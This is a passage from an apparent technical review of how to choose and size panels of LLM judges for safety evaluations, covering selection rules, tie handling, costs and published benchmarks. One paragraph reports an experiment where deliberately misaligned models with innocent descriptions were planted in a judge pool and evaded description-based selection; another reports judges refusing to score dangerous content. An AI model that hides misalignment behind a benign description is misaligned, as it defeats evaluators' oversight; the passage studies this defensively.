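This study selected its best panels on the same 1,000 items it used to score them, so selection noise inflates the gains. A gain of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000. Suppose a top-k panel and an alternative are equally good, but on 50 of the 1,000 items only one of them is right. Chance alone then gives the gap between them a standard deviation of about √50, or 7 items, which is 0.7 points. The search compared the top-k panel with 3,645 alternatives at size five and 6,475 at size seven, so the highest-scoring alternative could easily come out a point or two ahead by chance. Most of the accuracy gains in the table are no larger than that.

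The gains in variety are probably more reliable, at least on MNLI and SNLI. Li and colleagues searched for the most varied panel on half of the items and measured its variety on the other half, over 50 random splits. This panel was more varied than the full pool by a median of 0.69 annotators on MNLI, 0.66 on SNLI and 0.04 on AlphaNLI. A search on all the items had given gains of about 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, so most of the gain remained on MNLI and SNLI but almost none on AlphaNLI. Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because Li and colleagues used the second half of the items to choose the panel's size.

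They also repeated the comparison with six of the judges replaced and with all the usable items in each dataset, about 1,500 to 1,600. Replacing up to two panel members again raised variety, by 23.5 to 47.8%, but raised accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.26 percentage points. The smallest gain equals half an item, which is possible because a tied vote earned partial credit.

In one clear exception, with the six new judges but only the original sample of items, the top five judges on MNLI had the highest accuracy of all 201,376 panels. Top-k can therefore be the best choice for a majority vote, but an evaluator needs labelled data to know whether it is.

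### Choosing for difference alone

Even if weaker but different judges can improve a panel, selecting for difference alone is risky because a measure of diversity can rise or fall with the members' ability. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, a 2026 audit by Donghwan Kim cited by Li and colleagues, separates the part of a majority vote's gain that comes from diverse members from the part that comes from capable ones.

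Li and colleagues' own data show that, on a task like AlphaNLI, an evaluator who maximises variety without checking ability could pick a bad panel. They ranked thousands of random panels of the same size by variety and by how well each panel fitted the human distribution. The two rankings were almost identical on MNLI, with correlations of at least 0.96, but on AlphaNLI the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.42. When they divided each panel's error by the average error of its members, the AlphaNLI correlations rose to between 0.94 and 0.96, so most of the mismatch was due to differences in ability.

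The same conflict appears when a panel grows by one member. Li and colleagues took random panels of four judges and added each remaining judge in turn, for more than 54,000 additions per task. In 0.6 to 3.9% of these additions, variety and fit moved in opposite directions by at least 1% each, both on the full set of items and on each half of it. Such conflicts are rare enough that variety is a reasonable guide for choosing a new member, though the panel's error is a better one.

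Taking at most one judge per developer is an easier way to seek variety. Li and colleagues compared 2,000 random panels of nine with 2,000 that followed this rule. Median variety was the same on MNLI (3.38) and about 2% higher with the rule on SNLI and AlphaNLI. Kohli applied a similar rule to nine judges and found that effective votes fell. Li and colleagues' result is better, but the gains are tiny compared with those from choosing replacements by their measured errors.

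### Yes-or-no questions and forecasts

Turkmen and colleagues ran experiments that resemble safety labelling in form, because each model answers only true or false. They turned medical exam questions from MedMCQA into true-or-false questions by asking whether a given option was correct. They also used MMLU, a general knowledge test, and IMDB film reviews, which models had to label as positive or negative. Greedy selection by information gain consistently beat top-k selection with the same number of models on all three datasets.

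One of their examples shows how a panel of stronger models can do worse than a weaker one. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B accepted the true statement that axonal transport, the movement of material along a nerve fibre, runs in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected it, but the panel of four, with an average accuracy of 72%, was still right. A panel with an average accuracy of 81% was wrong because almost all of its GPT models made the same mistake. A single example can't show how often this happens, and beating top-k doesn't show that a panel would beat one chosen at random. The result may also not carry over to a simple majority vote, since they used a different pooling rule.

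Epidemic forecasters face a similar choice when they combine predictions from many research teams into one, much as a judge panel averages harm scores. Using past forecasts of influenza and COVID-19, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* that a combined forecast needs more than three models to be robustly accurate, and that each further model helps less. This is a reason to distrust a random panel of three judges, where one bad judge supplies a third of the average score.

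Forecasters also learn within weeks who was right, so they get a calibration set with little extra effort. Even so, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, write that practical guidance on building forecast ensembles has been scarce. Organisers still have to decide whether to include every model equally or favour those with a good record.

### Why answering questions differs from judging

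Most other experiments on selection rules use teams of models that answer questions, and their results apply only partly to judge panels. A team that answers questions may need only one member to be right, as long as a selector can pick out the right answer, but a judge panel usually has no such selector.

Wrong answers to an open question also tend to scatter. If four of ten models correctly answer 42 and the other six give six different numbers, 42 wins the vote. But if four of ten judges correctly label a response as harmful and the other six label it "safe", the wrong label wins. A weak member therefore harms a judge panel more than a team that votes on open answers.

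Some ways of combining models have no counterpart in judge panels, such as routing, which sends each question to a single model, and weight merging, which blends the parameters of several models into one. The candidate pools in these experiments are also often very uneven, with some models hundreds of times larger than others, so a random draw can easily produce a terrible team. In the 32-judge study, by contrast, individual accuracy on SNLI ranged only from 71 to 85%.

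### When deliberate choices do worse than random ones

Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, 2026) tested eight ways of choosing a team from 23 models with 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They ranked the models by size, by accuracy, by how different their correct answers were, by how different their errors were, or by accuracy combined with either kind of difference. They also grouped models by family, and asked GPT-5 to choose from descriptions. As a baseline, they drew five random teams at each of five sizes, from 3 to 20 models. The teams answered hard science questions by routing, by majority vote or by letting another model select the best answer.

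Most deliberately chosen teams did worse than their own best member, and often worse than the random teams. When a model selected the answer, nearly all the deliberately chosen teams did worse than the random ones on Humanity's Last Exam, the largest and hardest of the three benchmarks, and about as well as them on the other two.

Much of this seemingly strong evidence against careful selection comes from how the study measures success. Marjanović and colleagues mainly report a team's gain over its own best member. A team of strong models that scores 29% when its best member scores 30% gets −1, while a team of weak models that scores 16% when its best member scores 15% gets +1, so the weak team ranks higher with just over half the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most accurate model in the pool, belongs to every team that the accuracy rule chose but to none of the random teams of three or five,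 so the random teams had a much lower score to beat. Marjanović and colleagues also report plain accuracy, and note that the differences between teams are less stark on that measure.

A mixed team also had to beat the best single model after that model had pooled its own answers. Each model answered every question five times. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best single model was right 29.4% of the time with one answer, 32.2% with a majority vote over its five answers, and 36.5% when another model selected from the five.

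Two of the eight rules, ranking by accuracy and ranking by accuracy combined with error difference, chose exactly the same models for teams of three and five. Ranking by error difference alone favors weak models, because they make unusual mistakes. Its first five choices included Qwen3.5-2B, Chem-R-8B and cosmosage, the three least accurate models in the pool. Majority-vote accuracy fell steeply for teams chosen this way on two of the benchmarks.

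Teams chosen by the family rule did best relative to their own members, especially a pair of Gemma 4 models. These teams had only two to five models, while most of the other rules allowed up to 20, and in this study larger teams nearly always did worse. The result may have as much to do with the teams' small size and their members' similar ability as with shared family, so it is poor support for building a judge panel from one family.

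A model's description was an unreliable guide to its ability. Cosmosage and Chem-R-8B are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in cosmology and chemistry, but the ordinary Llama model matched or beat them on physics and chemistry questions. An evaluator who wants a specialist judge for medical or cyber responses should first test whether it judges those responses better than a general model does.

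### Strong first, then different

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report ordinary scores in *You're Hired*, which makes their comparison with random teams easier to read. They chose teams of four from each of two pools, one containing ten versions of a small Qwen model with different training and the other containing 32 quite different models. The teams worked on school mathematics (GSM8K), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and short programming problems (MBPP), using four methods: routing, taking turns to revise a draft, merging weights, and ranking the answers before blending the best. Comparing the chosen team with the average of five random teams for each combination of pool, benchmark and method gives 24 comparisons.

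The table counts how often each rule beat that average.

| Selection rule | GSM8K (of 8) | TruthfulQA (of 8) | MBPP (of 8) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest individual scores | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Most different test scores | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Most different descriptions | 4 | 7 | 7 | 18 |
| Two best, then most similar abilities | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Two best, then most different abilities | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |

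Teams of the top scorers beat random teams only slightly more than half the time, but the size of the wins and losses varied widely. In the mixed pool, merging the four best mathematics models gave 85.1% on GSM8K, compared with 28.4% for random teams. On TruthfulQA in the same pool, the top scorers revised one another's drafts and got 24.8%, compared with 45.4% for random teams. Averaged over the eight comparisons for each task, the top scorers were about 22 points ahead on mathematics, 5 behind on TruthfulQA and 1 behind on programming. Teams of the four largest models, which the study tried only in the mixed pool, beat random teams in 6 of 12 comparisons.

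The last two rows are the most informative because both rules start with the same two models. Both estimate each model's abilities from the questions it gets right and take the two best performers. One rule then adds the candidates most similar to those two, and the other adds the least similar. Adding different models beat chance in 20 comparisons, and adding similar ones did so in 13. This fits the 32-judge study, where the improved panels kept most of their strong members and replaced one or two redundant ones.

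Choosing the models with the most different descriptions requires no testing, and it still won 18 times, but its losses were severe. On GSM8K in the mixed pool, it scored 21.7% with routing, while random teams averaged 49.6%, presumably because some of the models with unusual descriptions were bad at mathematics.

These counts deserve some caution because the 24 comparisons overlap, with the same teams appearing under several ways of working. The best rule was also one of more than a dozen that Cao and colleagues tried, so part of its record is probably luck. The average for random teams is imprecise because it comes from only five teams. In the mixed pool, random teams that ranked and blended their answers averaged 37.5% on GSM8K, with an interval of 25 points either way. This spread is also a reason not to draw a single team at random from an uneven pool, because the evaluator gets one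 draw and not the average.

Two further tests are closer to safety work. One used CoCoNot, a benchmark of requests that a model should decline. Three selection rules carried over from other data scored between 38.6% and 48.6% with routing, compared with 44.3% for random teams. The best rule predicted a team's score from descriptions of its members. Its lead over the random teams was smaller than the spread among them, so it is weak evidence that the rule beats random selection.

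In the other test, Cao and colleagues planted up to six deliberately misaligned models in a pool of ten and gave them innocent descriptions. Selection rules that relied on descriptions excluded the misaligned models no better than chance. A rule that had another model interview every candidate did best, and discarding the weaker half of the pool before selecting for diversity also helped. This matters for evaluators who draw judges from a public repository, where a model's publisher usually writes its description.

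### Who selects the answer

In the comparison by Maryanskyy and colleagues, how a team's final answer was chosen mattered at least as much as which models were on the team. They gave teams of three models 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging code to writing policy arguments, and compared each team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means judges found the two equally good. The three judge models had also selected the final answers for some of the teams, which could have inflated those teams' scores, so the researchers repeated the comparison with independent judges.

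| Team | How the team settled on an answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges select | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges select | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus three times | Judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

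The mixed teams did well only when outside judges selected the answer. When the members voted for the best answer themselves, the same three models did no better than Opus alone. Each member may have preferred its own answer, which would produce a three-way tie, and the study broke ties at random. Blending the answers gave the worst results. Using three copies of Opus didn't help because the outside judges couldn't tell their answers apart.

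The team did better with Haiku than with GPT-5.4, although Haiku is much weaker and cheaper. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the swap also removed GPT-5.4, so the benefit may not come from Haiku's weakness.

The original judges barely agreed about the team of three strong models, with a kappa of 0.095. The independent panel's figures exclude one of its three original judges, which rated 99.6% of its comparisons as ties. The study compared a few hand-picked teams with one strong model but included no random teams, so it can't show whether the chosen members did better than randomly chosen ones would have.

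Most judge panels reach a verdict by majority vote, so the row where the members vote is the closest match for them. The match isn't exact, because these models voted on which answer was best, not on whether a response was harmful. But the mixed team's advantage depended on outside judges who could recognise a good answer, and a panel that labels responses as safe or harmful has no such judges unless people review its split votes.

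## Experiments on panel size

Changing the number of judges on a panel also changes who is on it, and most experiments on panel size don't separate these effects. Where they can be separated, membership usually matters more than size. With majority voting or averaging, the first three to five judges provide most of the benefit.

### Removing one judge at a time

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the size of four panels that looked for faulty steps in 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each judge first listed the faulty steps independently. The judges then debated their findings, and a moderator model wrote the final list. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of faulty steps the panel caught and the percentage of correct steps it did not flag.

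The experiments shrank a panel by repeatedly removing the judge with the fewest unique catches, meaning real faults that no other judge on the panel had found. For example, if judge A finds faults 1 to 6, B finds 1 to 5 and C finds only 7, B is removed first because A found all the same faults, even though B found five times as many as C. Unique catches were recounted after every removal. This matters when two judges are near-copies, because each has few unique catches while both are present, but removing one may make the other essential.

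| Panel | Five judges | Four | Three | Two | Best judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 83.9 (GPT-5.4) |
| Frontier models without GPT-5.4 | – | 81.7 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 73.7 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Large open-weight models | 80.2 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 69.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Small and medium open-weight models | 80.8 | 79.7 | 76.8 | 73.5 | 65.4 (gpt-oss-120b) |

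The frontier panel did as well with two judges as with five because its performance depended mostly on GPT-5.4, which was one of the two. Removing only GPT-5.4 lowered the panel's score by 2.7 points. The panel of small and medium models had no similarly dominant judge, and its score fell by 7.3 points when it was reduced to two judges.

These curves probably make small panels look better than they would usually be. The removal rule needs human labels to tell real faults from false alarms, and Wang and colleagues scored the panels on the same 200 solutions they had used to choose the removals. If an evaluator dropped judges at random, scores would probably fall further. The rule also ignores false alarms, so a judge that flagged every step would never be removed. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, but comparisons between panels are somewhat more precise because the panels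 share judges and solutions. Changing only the moderator moved the open-weight panels' scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points, so a one-point difference between sizes is weak evidence that one size is better.

Averaging over many panels of each size better separates the effect of panel size from the effect of which models are included. Kohli averaged over every subset of the nine judges and found that five judges gave 90% of the full panel's effective votes. Li and colleagues extrapolated from their 32 judges to an unlimited number of similar ones. On the three language-inference tasks, the 32-judge panel's fit, expressed as an equivalent number of human annotators, was 94 to 96% of the extrapolated limit.

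### Why the best size keeps moving

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) pick a new panel for every item. Their system, Jury-on-Demand, uses features such as a text's length and topic to predict how likely each of ten judges is to match the human score. It then averages the scores of the judges most likely to match, giving more weight to those with higher predictions. The researchers varied the panel from one to nine judges and measured how closely its ranking of items matched the human ranking. Performance peaked at seven to eight judges for rating the completeness of summaries, and at five and again at eight for rating whether answers stuck to their source documents.

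The system adds the most promising judges first, so the decline after the peak doesn't show that nine equally good judges would be worse than eight. The peak is also unstable. When the system used validation data to choose its own panel size, it chose three judges for the source-document task and seven for summaries. The summary panel shrank to five or six judges when Li, Wang and colleagues removed some of the text features, but its rank correlation with human scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.49. The curve seems to be nearly flat around its top, so there is little reason for an evaluator to copy its exact peak.

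Panel membership has an even clearer effect in *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which eight small open-weight judges compared pairs of chatbot replies. The researchers tested one chosen subset of judges at each panel size. The table gives the correlation between the panel's ranking of the replies and the human ranking, multiplied by 100. The second row uses their own method, which needs no human labels and gives more weight to judges whose comparisons are consistent with one another.

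| Pooling | 2 judges | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 46.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Weighted by consistency | 53.0 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 59.9 |

Removing one judge from the full panel of eight lowered performance by 4.8 points, while removing five, leaving three, raised it by a point. With weighting, performance varied less between panels of three and six judges, but weighting didn't make up for the judge missing from the panel of seven.

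Choosing the strongest judge would have improved results more here than choosing the right panel size. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, scored 56.6 with simple averaging, higher than every averaged panel in the table. With a ranking method that uses only which reply won each comparison, Gemma alone scored 63.7, slightly above the best result for a panel of any size (63.5).

### Extra votes from the same model

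Asking one model several times is the cheapest way to enlarge a panel, but it barely helps under a majority vote. Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on 419 pairs of responses, some designed to mislead judges. A single vote was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5%, and a majority of five 48.2%, a gain of about eight pairs over a single vote.

This judge was right less than half the time, so if its votes had been independent, adding more should have lowered its accuracy, to 44.5% with three votes and 43.1% with five. But the votes were far from independent. Error correlations between repeated votes from the Qwen judges were at least 0.94 on this dataset, so even an unlimited number of votes would be equivalent to at most about 1.06 independent ones. The correlations were lower for the MiniMax judges, at about 0.7. Even so, under the beta-binomial model, a judge that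 is right 70% of the time would gain less than half a percentage point from three votes with that correlation.

Wang and colleagues found the same with a stronger model. Three separate runs of gpt-oss-120b scored between 67.3 and 69.3, and a majority vote over them scored 67.4.

### Odd sizes, even sizes and ties

Under a majority vote, a panel should normally grow by two judges at a time. If a panel of four settles ties by a coin flip, deleting one vote at random would give the same result. A 4–0 or 3–1 vote keeps the same winner whichever vote is deleted, and a 2–2 tie becomes 2–1 for either side with equal probability. The accuracy of the panel of four therefore equals the average accuracy of the four three-judge panels it contains. The same argument works for every even size and any pattern of shared errors, so an even panel can't be more accurate than the best odd panel it contains.

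Other tie rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Many evaluators flag a response only if more than half of the judges do, so a tie counts as safe. Going from three judges to four then raises the number of flags required from two to three. If judges are right 70% of the time and the correlation between them is 0.4, adding the fourth judge increases missed violations from 27.8% to 35.0% and cuts false alarms from 27.8% to 20.7%. Counting ties as harmful reverses the effect. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results, because it can change a system's measured failure rate.

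Panels with an even number of judges are much more attractive if ties go to a person. Two judges of this kind disagree on 25.2% of responses. If a person settles those ties correctly, final accuracy is 82.6%, compared with 73.6% for a majority vote of nine judges without a person.

An odd panel can still tie if judges have three labels to choose from, such as "safe", "harmful" and "unclear". Taking the median on a graded scale causes a similar problem when the number of judges is even, because there are two middle scores. If four judges give 2, 2, 4 and 5, the median could be 2 or 4. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated both medians for their four-judge panels. A plain average works equally well for odd and even panels.

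### Bigger panels agree less often

Unanimous verdicts become rarer as a panel grows, because each added judge might dissent. They also become more reliable, but shared errors slow this improvement considerably. The judges in the table are again right 70% of the time.

| Judges | Unanimous, independent | Wrong when unanimous | Unanimous, correlation 0.4 | Wrong when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
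| 3 | 37.0% | 7.3% | 62.2% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 1.4% | 48.9% | 15.5% |
| 9 | 4.0% | 0.05% | 36.9% | 11.5% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence. With these correlated judges, the unanimous verdicts would be right only 80% of the time and the 2–1 verdicts 59%. Such confidence ratings therefore need checking against human labels, and ratings set for a panel of three can't be reused for a panel of nine.

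Larger panels split more often, so sending every split verdict to people also creates more review work. In this example, the share of responses needing review rises from 38% with three judges to 51% with five and 63% with nine, while the share of all responses with an uncorrected unanimous error falls from 12.2% to 7.6% and then 4.2%.

Very low agreement suggests a problem that adding judges won't solve. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of a safety patch for open-weight models, the three judges were unanimous on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses. Three judges choosing randomly between two labels would be unanimous 25% of the time. Some of the scoring rubrics may have allowed more than two labels, which would make agreement less likely, but the instructions or the judges would still need attention before adding a fourth judge.

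### When to stop adding judges

An evaluator can decide when to stop adding judges by comparing the benefit of the next few judges with the benefit of spending the same money on human labels. For a majority vote, this takes three steps.

1. Run the candidate judges on a calibration set, and estimate their average accuracy and error correlation.
2. Calculate how many more verdicts would be right with two more judges.
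3. Divide the cost of those judges by that gain, and stop when people can correct verdicts for less.

In the beta-binomial model, if judges are right 70% of the time with a correlation of 0.4, going from three judges to five corrects 4.0% of verdicts but turns another 3.2% from right to wrong. The net gain in accuracy is about 0.8 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues report that a single Claude Opus 4.6 judgment of one long mathematical solution cost about 40 cents. A panel of three gpt-oss-120b judges, with a fourth call to combine their findings, cost 3.3 cents, or a little under a cent per call. The calculation below uses rough prices of 1 cent and 40 cents per judgment and assumes that a human label costs $2 and is always right. Human labels go to responses on which the current panel is split by one vote, because they help most there. A single judge has no split votes, so in that case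 the person relabels responses at random.

| Panel grows from | Accuracy | Cost per extra correct verdict, 1-cent judges | Same, 40-cent judges | Same, human labels instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 70.0% to 72.2% | $0.93 | $37 | $6.67 |
| 3 to 5 | 72.2% to 72.9% | $2.57 | $103 | $4.83 |
| 5 to 7 | 72.9% to 73.3% | $5.03 | $201 | $4.49 |
| 7 to 9 | 73.3% to 73.6% | $8.31 | $332 | $4.35 |

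With 1-cent judges, the evaluator should use five and spend any remaining money on human labels. One judge is enough at 40 cents, because even the first two additional judges cost more than five times as much per correction as human labels.

The best panel size doesn't depend much on the exact correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the 1-cent panel is still best with five models, and at 0.3 it is best with seven. Seven is also best if people are right only 90% of the time on split verdicts, because their labels then correct fewer errors per dollar.

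Comparing the two panels directly on the calibration set takes far more labels than estimating the correlation, though the correlation method relies on the beta-binomial model. These panels of three and five would give different verdicts on only about 7% of responses, and confirming a 0.8-point gain at two standard errors would take around 4,700 labelled responses. At $2 each, those labels would cost $9,400, while the two extra judges would cost $200 on an evaluation of 10,000 responses.

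Using several annotators per item makes the calibration set more expensive, but three may be enough. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether an LLM can replace human annotators, compared three labels per item with ten on six datasets where people often disagree. Three labels led to the same conclusion as ten in 49 of 55 cases. For 300 items at $2 a label, three annotators per item cost $1,800 and ten cost $6,000.

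The calculation treats new judges as typical of the pool. If a candidate is much better or makes unusual mistakes, the evaluator should use that candidate's errors on the calibration set instead. The evaluator should also include the best single judge in the comparison, because it beat every averaged panel that Qian and colleagues tried.

A panel that averages scores can add judges one at a time. By the variance formula for random panels, m judges achieve 1 − 1/m of the greatest possible reduction in error, which is 67% with three judges, 80% with five and 89% with nine. The correlation between judges determines the size of the greatest possible reduction, but not the share of it that a given number of judges achieves.

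### When any flag counts

If one flag is enough to count a response as harmful, each new judge can catch a violation that the others missed, which can justify a much larger panel. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and that each judge catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4 on both harmful and safe responses.

| Judges | Violations missed, majority | Violations missed, any member flags | Safe responses flagged, any member flags |
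|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 190 |
| 3 | 139 | 61 | 381 |
| 5 | 135 | 38 | 491 |
| 9 | 132 | 21 | 628 |

Under majority vote, adding a fourth and fifth judge catches only four more violations, at about $51 per violation if each judgment costs 1 cent. Under the any-member rule, the same two judges catch 23 more, at about $20 per violation, including $2 for a person to check each additional flag. The next four judges catch about 17 more, at about $43 per violation. Without them, people would have to read the unflagged responses to find the remaining violations, at almost $480 per violation.

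Wang and colleagues measured the same difference on real judges. With three runs of gpt-oss-120b, counting every step that any run flagged raised the score to 80.2, compared with 67.4 for majority vote. Each run alone caught about 54% of the faulty steps, and together they caught 74%. The published scores imply that false alarms on sound steps rose from about 7% to 13%. Even copies of one model can be worth adding under this rule, because each run catches different faults. The advantage may be smaller when judges label a whole response, since two judges can agree that a solution is wrong while pointing to different steps.

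False alarms are the main limit on the panel's size. On DeltaBench, a second and harder dataset of faulty reasoning, combining the flags of three runs raised the share of faults caught from about 42% to 62%, but false alarms also rose, from about 22% to 38%. Only 17% of the flagged sections were faulty, so a reviewer would have to read about six flags to find one fault. A single overcautious member can also cause many false alarms. If it flags 20% of safe responses, the panel in the example above will raise at least 1,900 false alarms, however accurate the other members are.

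Shared blind spots also limit the benefit of a larger panel. In the beta-binomial model, missed violations keep falling towards zero as the panel grows, but in practice there may be violations that every available AI model misses. Kohli's nine judges all got certain items wrong, and more judges like them might have got most of those wrong too.

The any-member rule also makes raw failure rates depend on panel size. In the example, three judges flag 8.2% of the system's responses and nine flag 11.1%, though its true failure rate is 5% in both cases. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) similarly lets any single judge reject an AI-written database query, so adding judges can only lower the acceptance rate. Under such a rule, two systems' rates are comparable only if the same panel judged both, or if people have checked the flags and estimated how many violations the panel missed.

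## How published safety benchmarks chose their judges

Four teams that recently built safety benchmarks explain their choice of judges in enough detail for readers to check it. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models help with weapons, political violence and crime when asked in English or Korean. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents that use tools in risky situations. *LISAA* (Cohen, Agmon and colleagues, 2024) covers users who unknowingly ask a chatbot for insecure advice, such as how to turn off reminders to change a password.

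All four teams ended up with three judges and a majority vote, but they got there by different routes.

| Team | Candidates | Human-labelled set | Selection rule | Judges chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 24 judge configurations (2,024 panels) | 97 tasks, 1,489 judgments | Highest F1 | HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini, Kimi K2 |
| Rein and colleagues | 15 models (455 panels) | 75 tasks, 2,908 judgments | Highest kappa | Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
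| Shang and colleagues | Five judges already in use | 243 judgments | Most capable model from each of three developers | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Cohen and colleagues | 63 models | 90 responses | Highest agreement with one another | GPT-5-mini, Grok-4-fast, Mistral-small-24b |

The judgment counts make some of these calibration sets look larger than they are. In the first two benchmarks, a judge answers several yes-or-no questions about each response, and a judge that misreads the response may get several of them wrong. The calibration sets for these two benchmarks contain 266 and about 300 responses.

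### F1 and kappa

Plain accuracy is a poor guide when failures are rare. If 5% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe is right 95% of the time. F1 avoids this by ignoring the safe responses that a judge correctly leaves alone. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful responses that it flags), which simplifies to

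F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

Cohen's kappa, like error consistency, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For kappa, chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned "harmful" labels at random, at the same rate as in their actual ratings.

Suppose people label 30 of 100 responses harmful and a judge also flags 30, including 24 of the same responses. The judge then has 6 false alarms and 6 misses, so its F1 is 48/60, or 0.80. The judge and the people agree on 88 of the 100 responses, a rate of 0.88. They would agree at a rate of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 by chance, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.71.

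Both numbers depend on how common harm is in the calibration set. If 5% of responses were harmful and this judge kept the same rates of misses and false alarms, it would agree with people slightly more often (91%), but its F1 would fall to 0.47 and its kappa to 0.43. Harmful responses usually make up a much larger share of calibration sets than of real use, so a good F1 in calibration doesn't mean that most of the judge's flags will be correct in real use.

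Kappa can also be low when raters agree on most items. Replies meet the disclaimer criteria in Rein and colleagues' rubrics if they state that the chatbot is not a clinician. Only about 5% do, so two raters would agree about 90% of the time by chance. The clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.274. Rein and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For a yes-or-no label with a "yes" rate of π, that term is 2π(1 − π), or about 0.095 here, so AC1 is 0.920.

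Pooling different kinds of criteria has the opposite effect and inflates the judge's kappa. Suppose a judge answered "not met" to every disclaimer criterion and "met" to every criterion about avoiding moralising, which replies meet 90% of the time, without reading any replies. Its kappa would be zero within each kind but high over the two kinds together. The chosen panel's kappa was 0.732 over all criteria and 0.563 when averaged over the seven kinds. The clinicians' agreement with one another also fell, from 0.640 to 0.434.

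On both measures, the panel agreed with the clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with each other. Rein and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the panel more expert than the clinicians, because a majority vote of three reduces the effect of a single rater's mistakes.

### A panel that works in only one language

Lee and colleagues built on FORTRESS, an earlier benchmark of national-security risks, and kept its three-judge majority vote. Each task has an English version and a Korean translation. Tasks that mention particular places or institutions also have a version in each language that replaces the American references with Korean ones. The team scored all 2,024 panels on each version.

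| Version of the task | Best panel | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, o4-mini | 0.882 |
| Translated into Korean | K-EXAONE, Kanana 2, o4-mini | 0.810 |
| English with Korean references | HyperCLOVA X, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.852 |
| Korean with Korean references | GPT-5.2, HyperCLOVA X, Solar Open | 0.855 |

The panel that won on the original English tasks scored 0.754 on the Korean tasks with Korean references, 0.101 below the best panel there. Lee and colleagues therefore adopted a panel of HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2, which won on none of the four versions but scored at least 0.783 on all of them. It averaged 0.828, while the published differences imply an average of about 0.803 for the English winner. Choosing it required no special rule, because it also had the highest F1 of all 2,024 panels (0.831) when the four versions were pooled. A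 team that had labelled only English responses would have picked the English winner and had no evidence that it was the wrong choice.

Chance probably accounts for part of the 0.101 gap. If every calibration task appears in all its versions, the totals (97 tasks and 266 versions) mean that 61 tasks have two versions and 36 have four. In that case, the 0.855 is the highest of 2,024 scores, each based on 36 responses. Solar Open, a member of that panel, had the lowest kappa (0.498) of the 14 individual judges listed for that version. It may correct the other two members' errors unusually well, or the panel may have scored well on those 36 responses by chance. The 0.882 is also inflated, although it comes from 97 responses.

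Some models also refuse to judge dangerous content. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 of any single judge (0.824), but returned verdicts on only 77.4% of the tasks. The missing verdicts are probably not a random sample, since the worst material is the most likely to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.823 and never refused. Lee and colleagues gave three reasons for adopting their final panel: its full coverage of the tasks, its F1 on every version, and its mix of Korean, American and Chinese developers.

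F1 may not have been the best measure to rank by. The benchmark reports a risk score, the weighted share of harmful items in a model's responses, averaged over tasks. F1 adds false alarms and misses, whereas in a failure rate like this one they cancel out. A judge with 10 false alarms and 10 misses counts the right number of harmful items, while one with 20 false alarms and no misses counts 20 too many. On the calibration tasks, the human labels gave a mean risk score of 0.347. The adopted panel gave 0.371, and four alternative panels came closer, with scores between 0.348 and 0.355.

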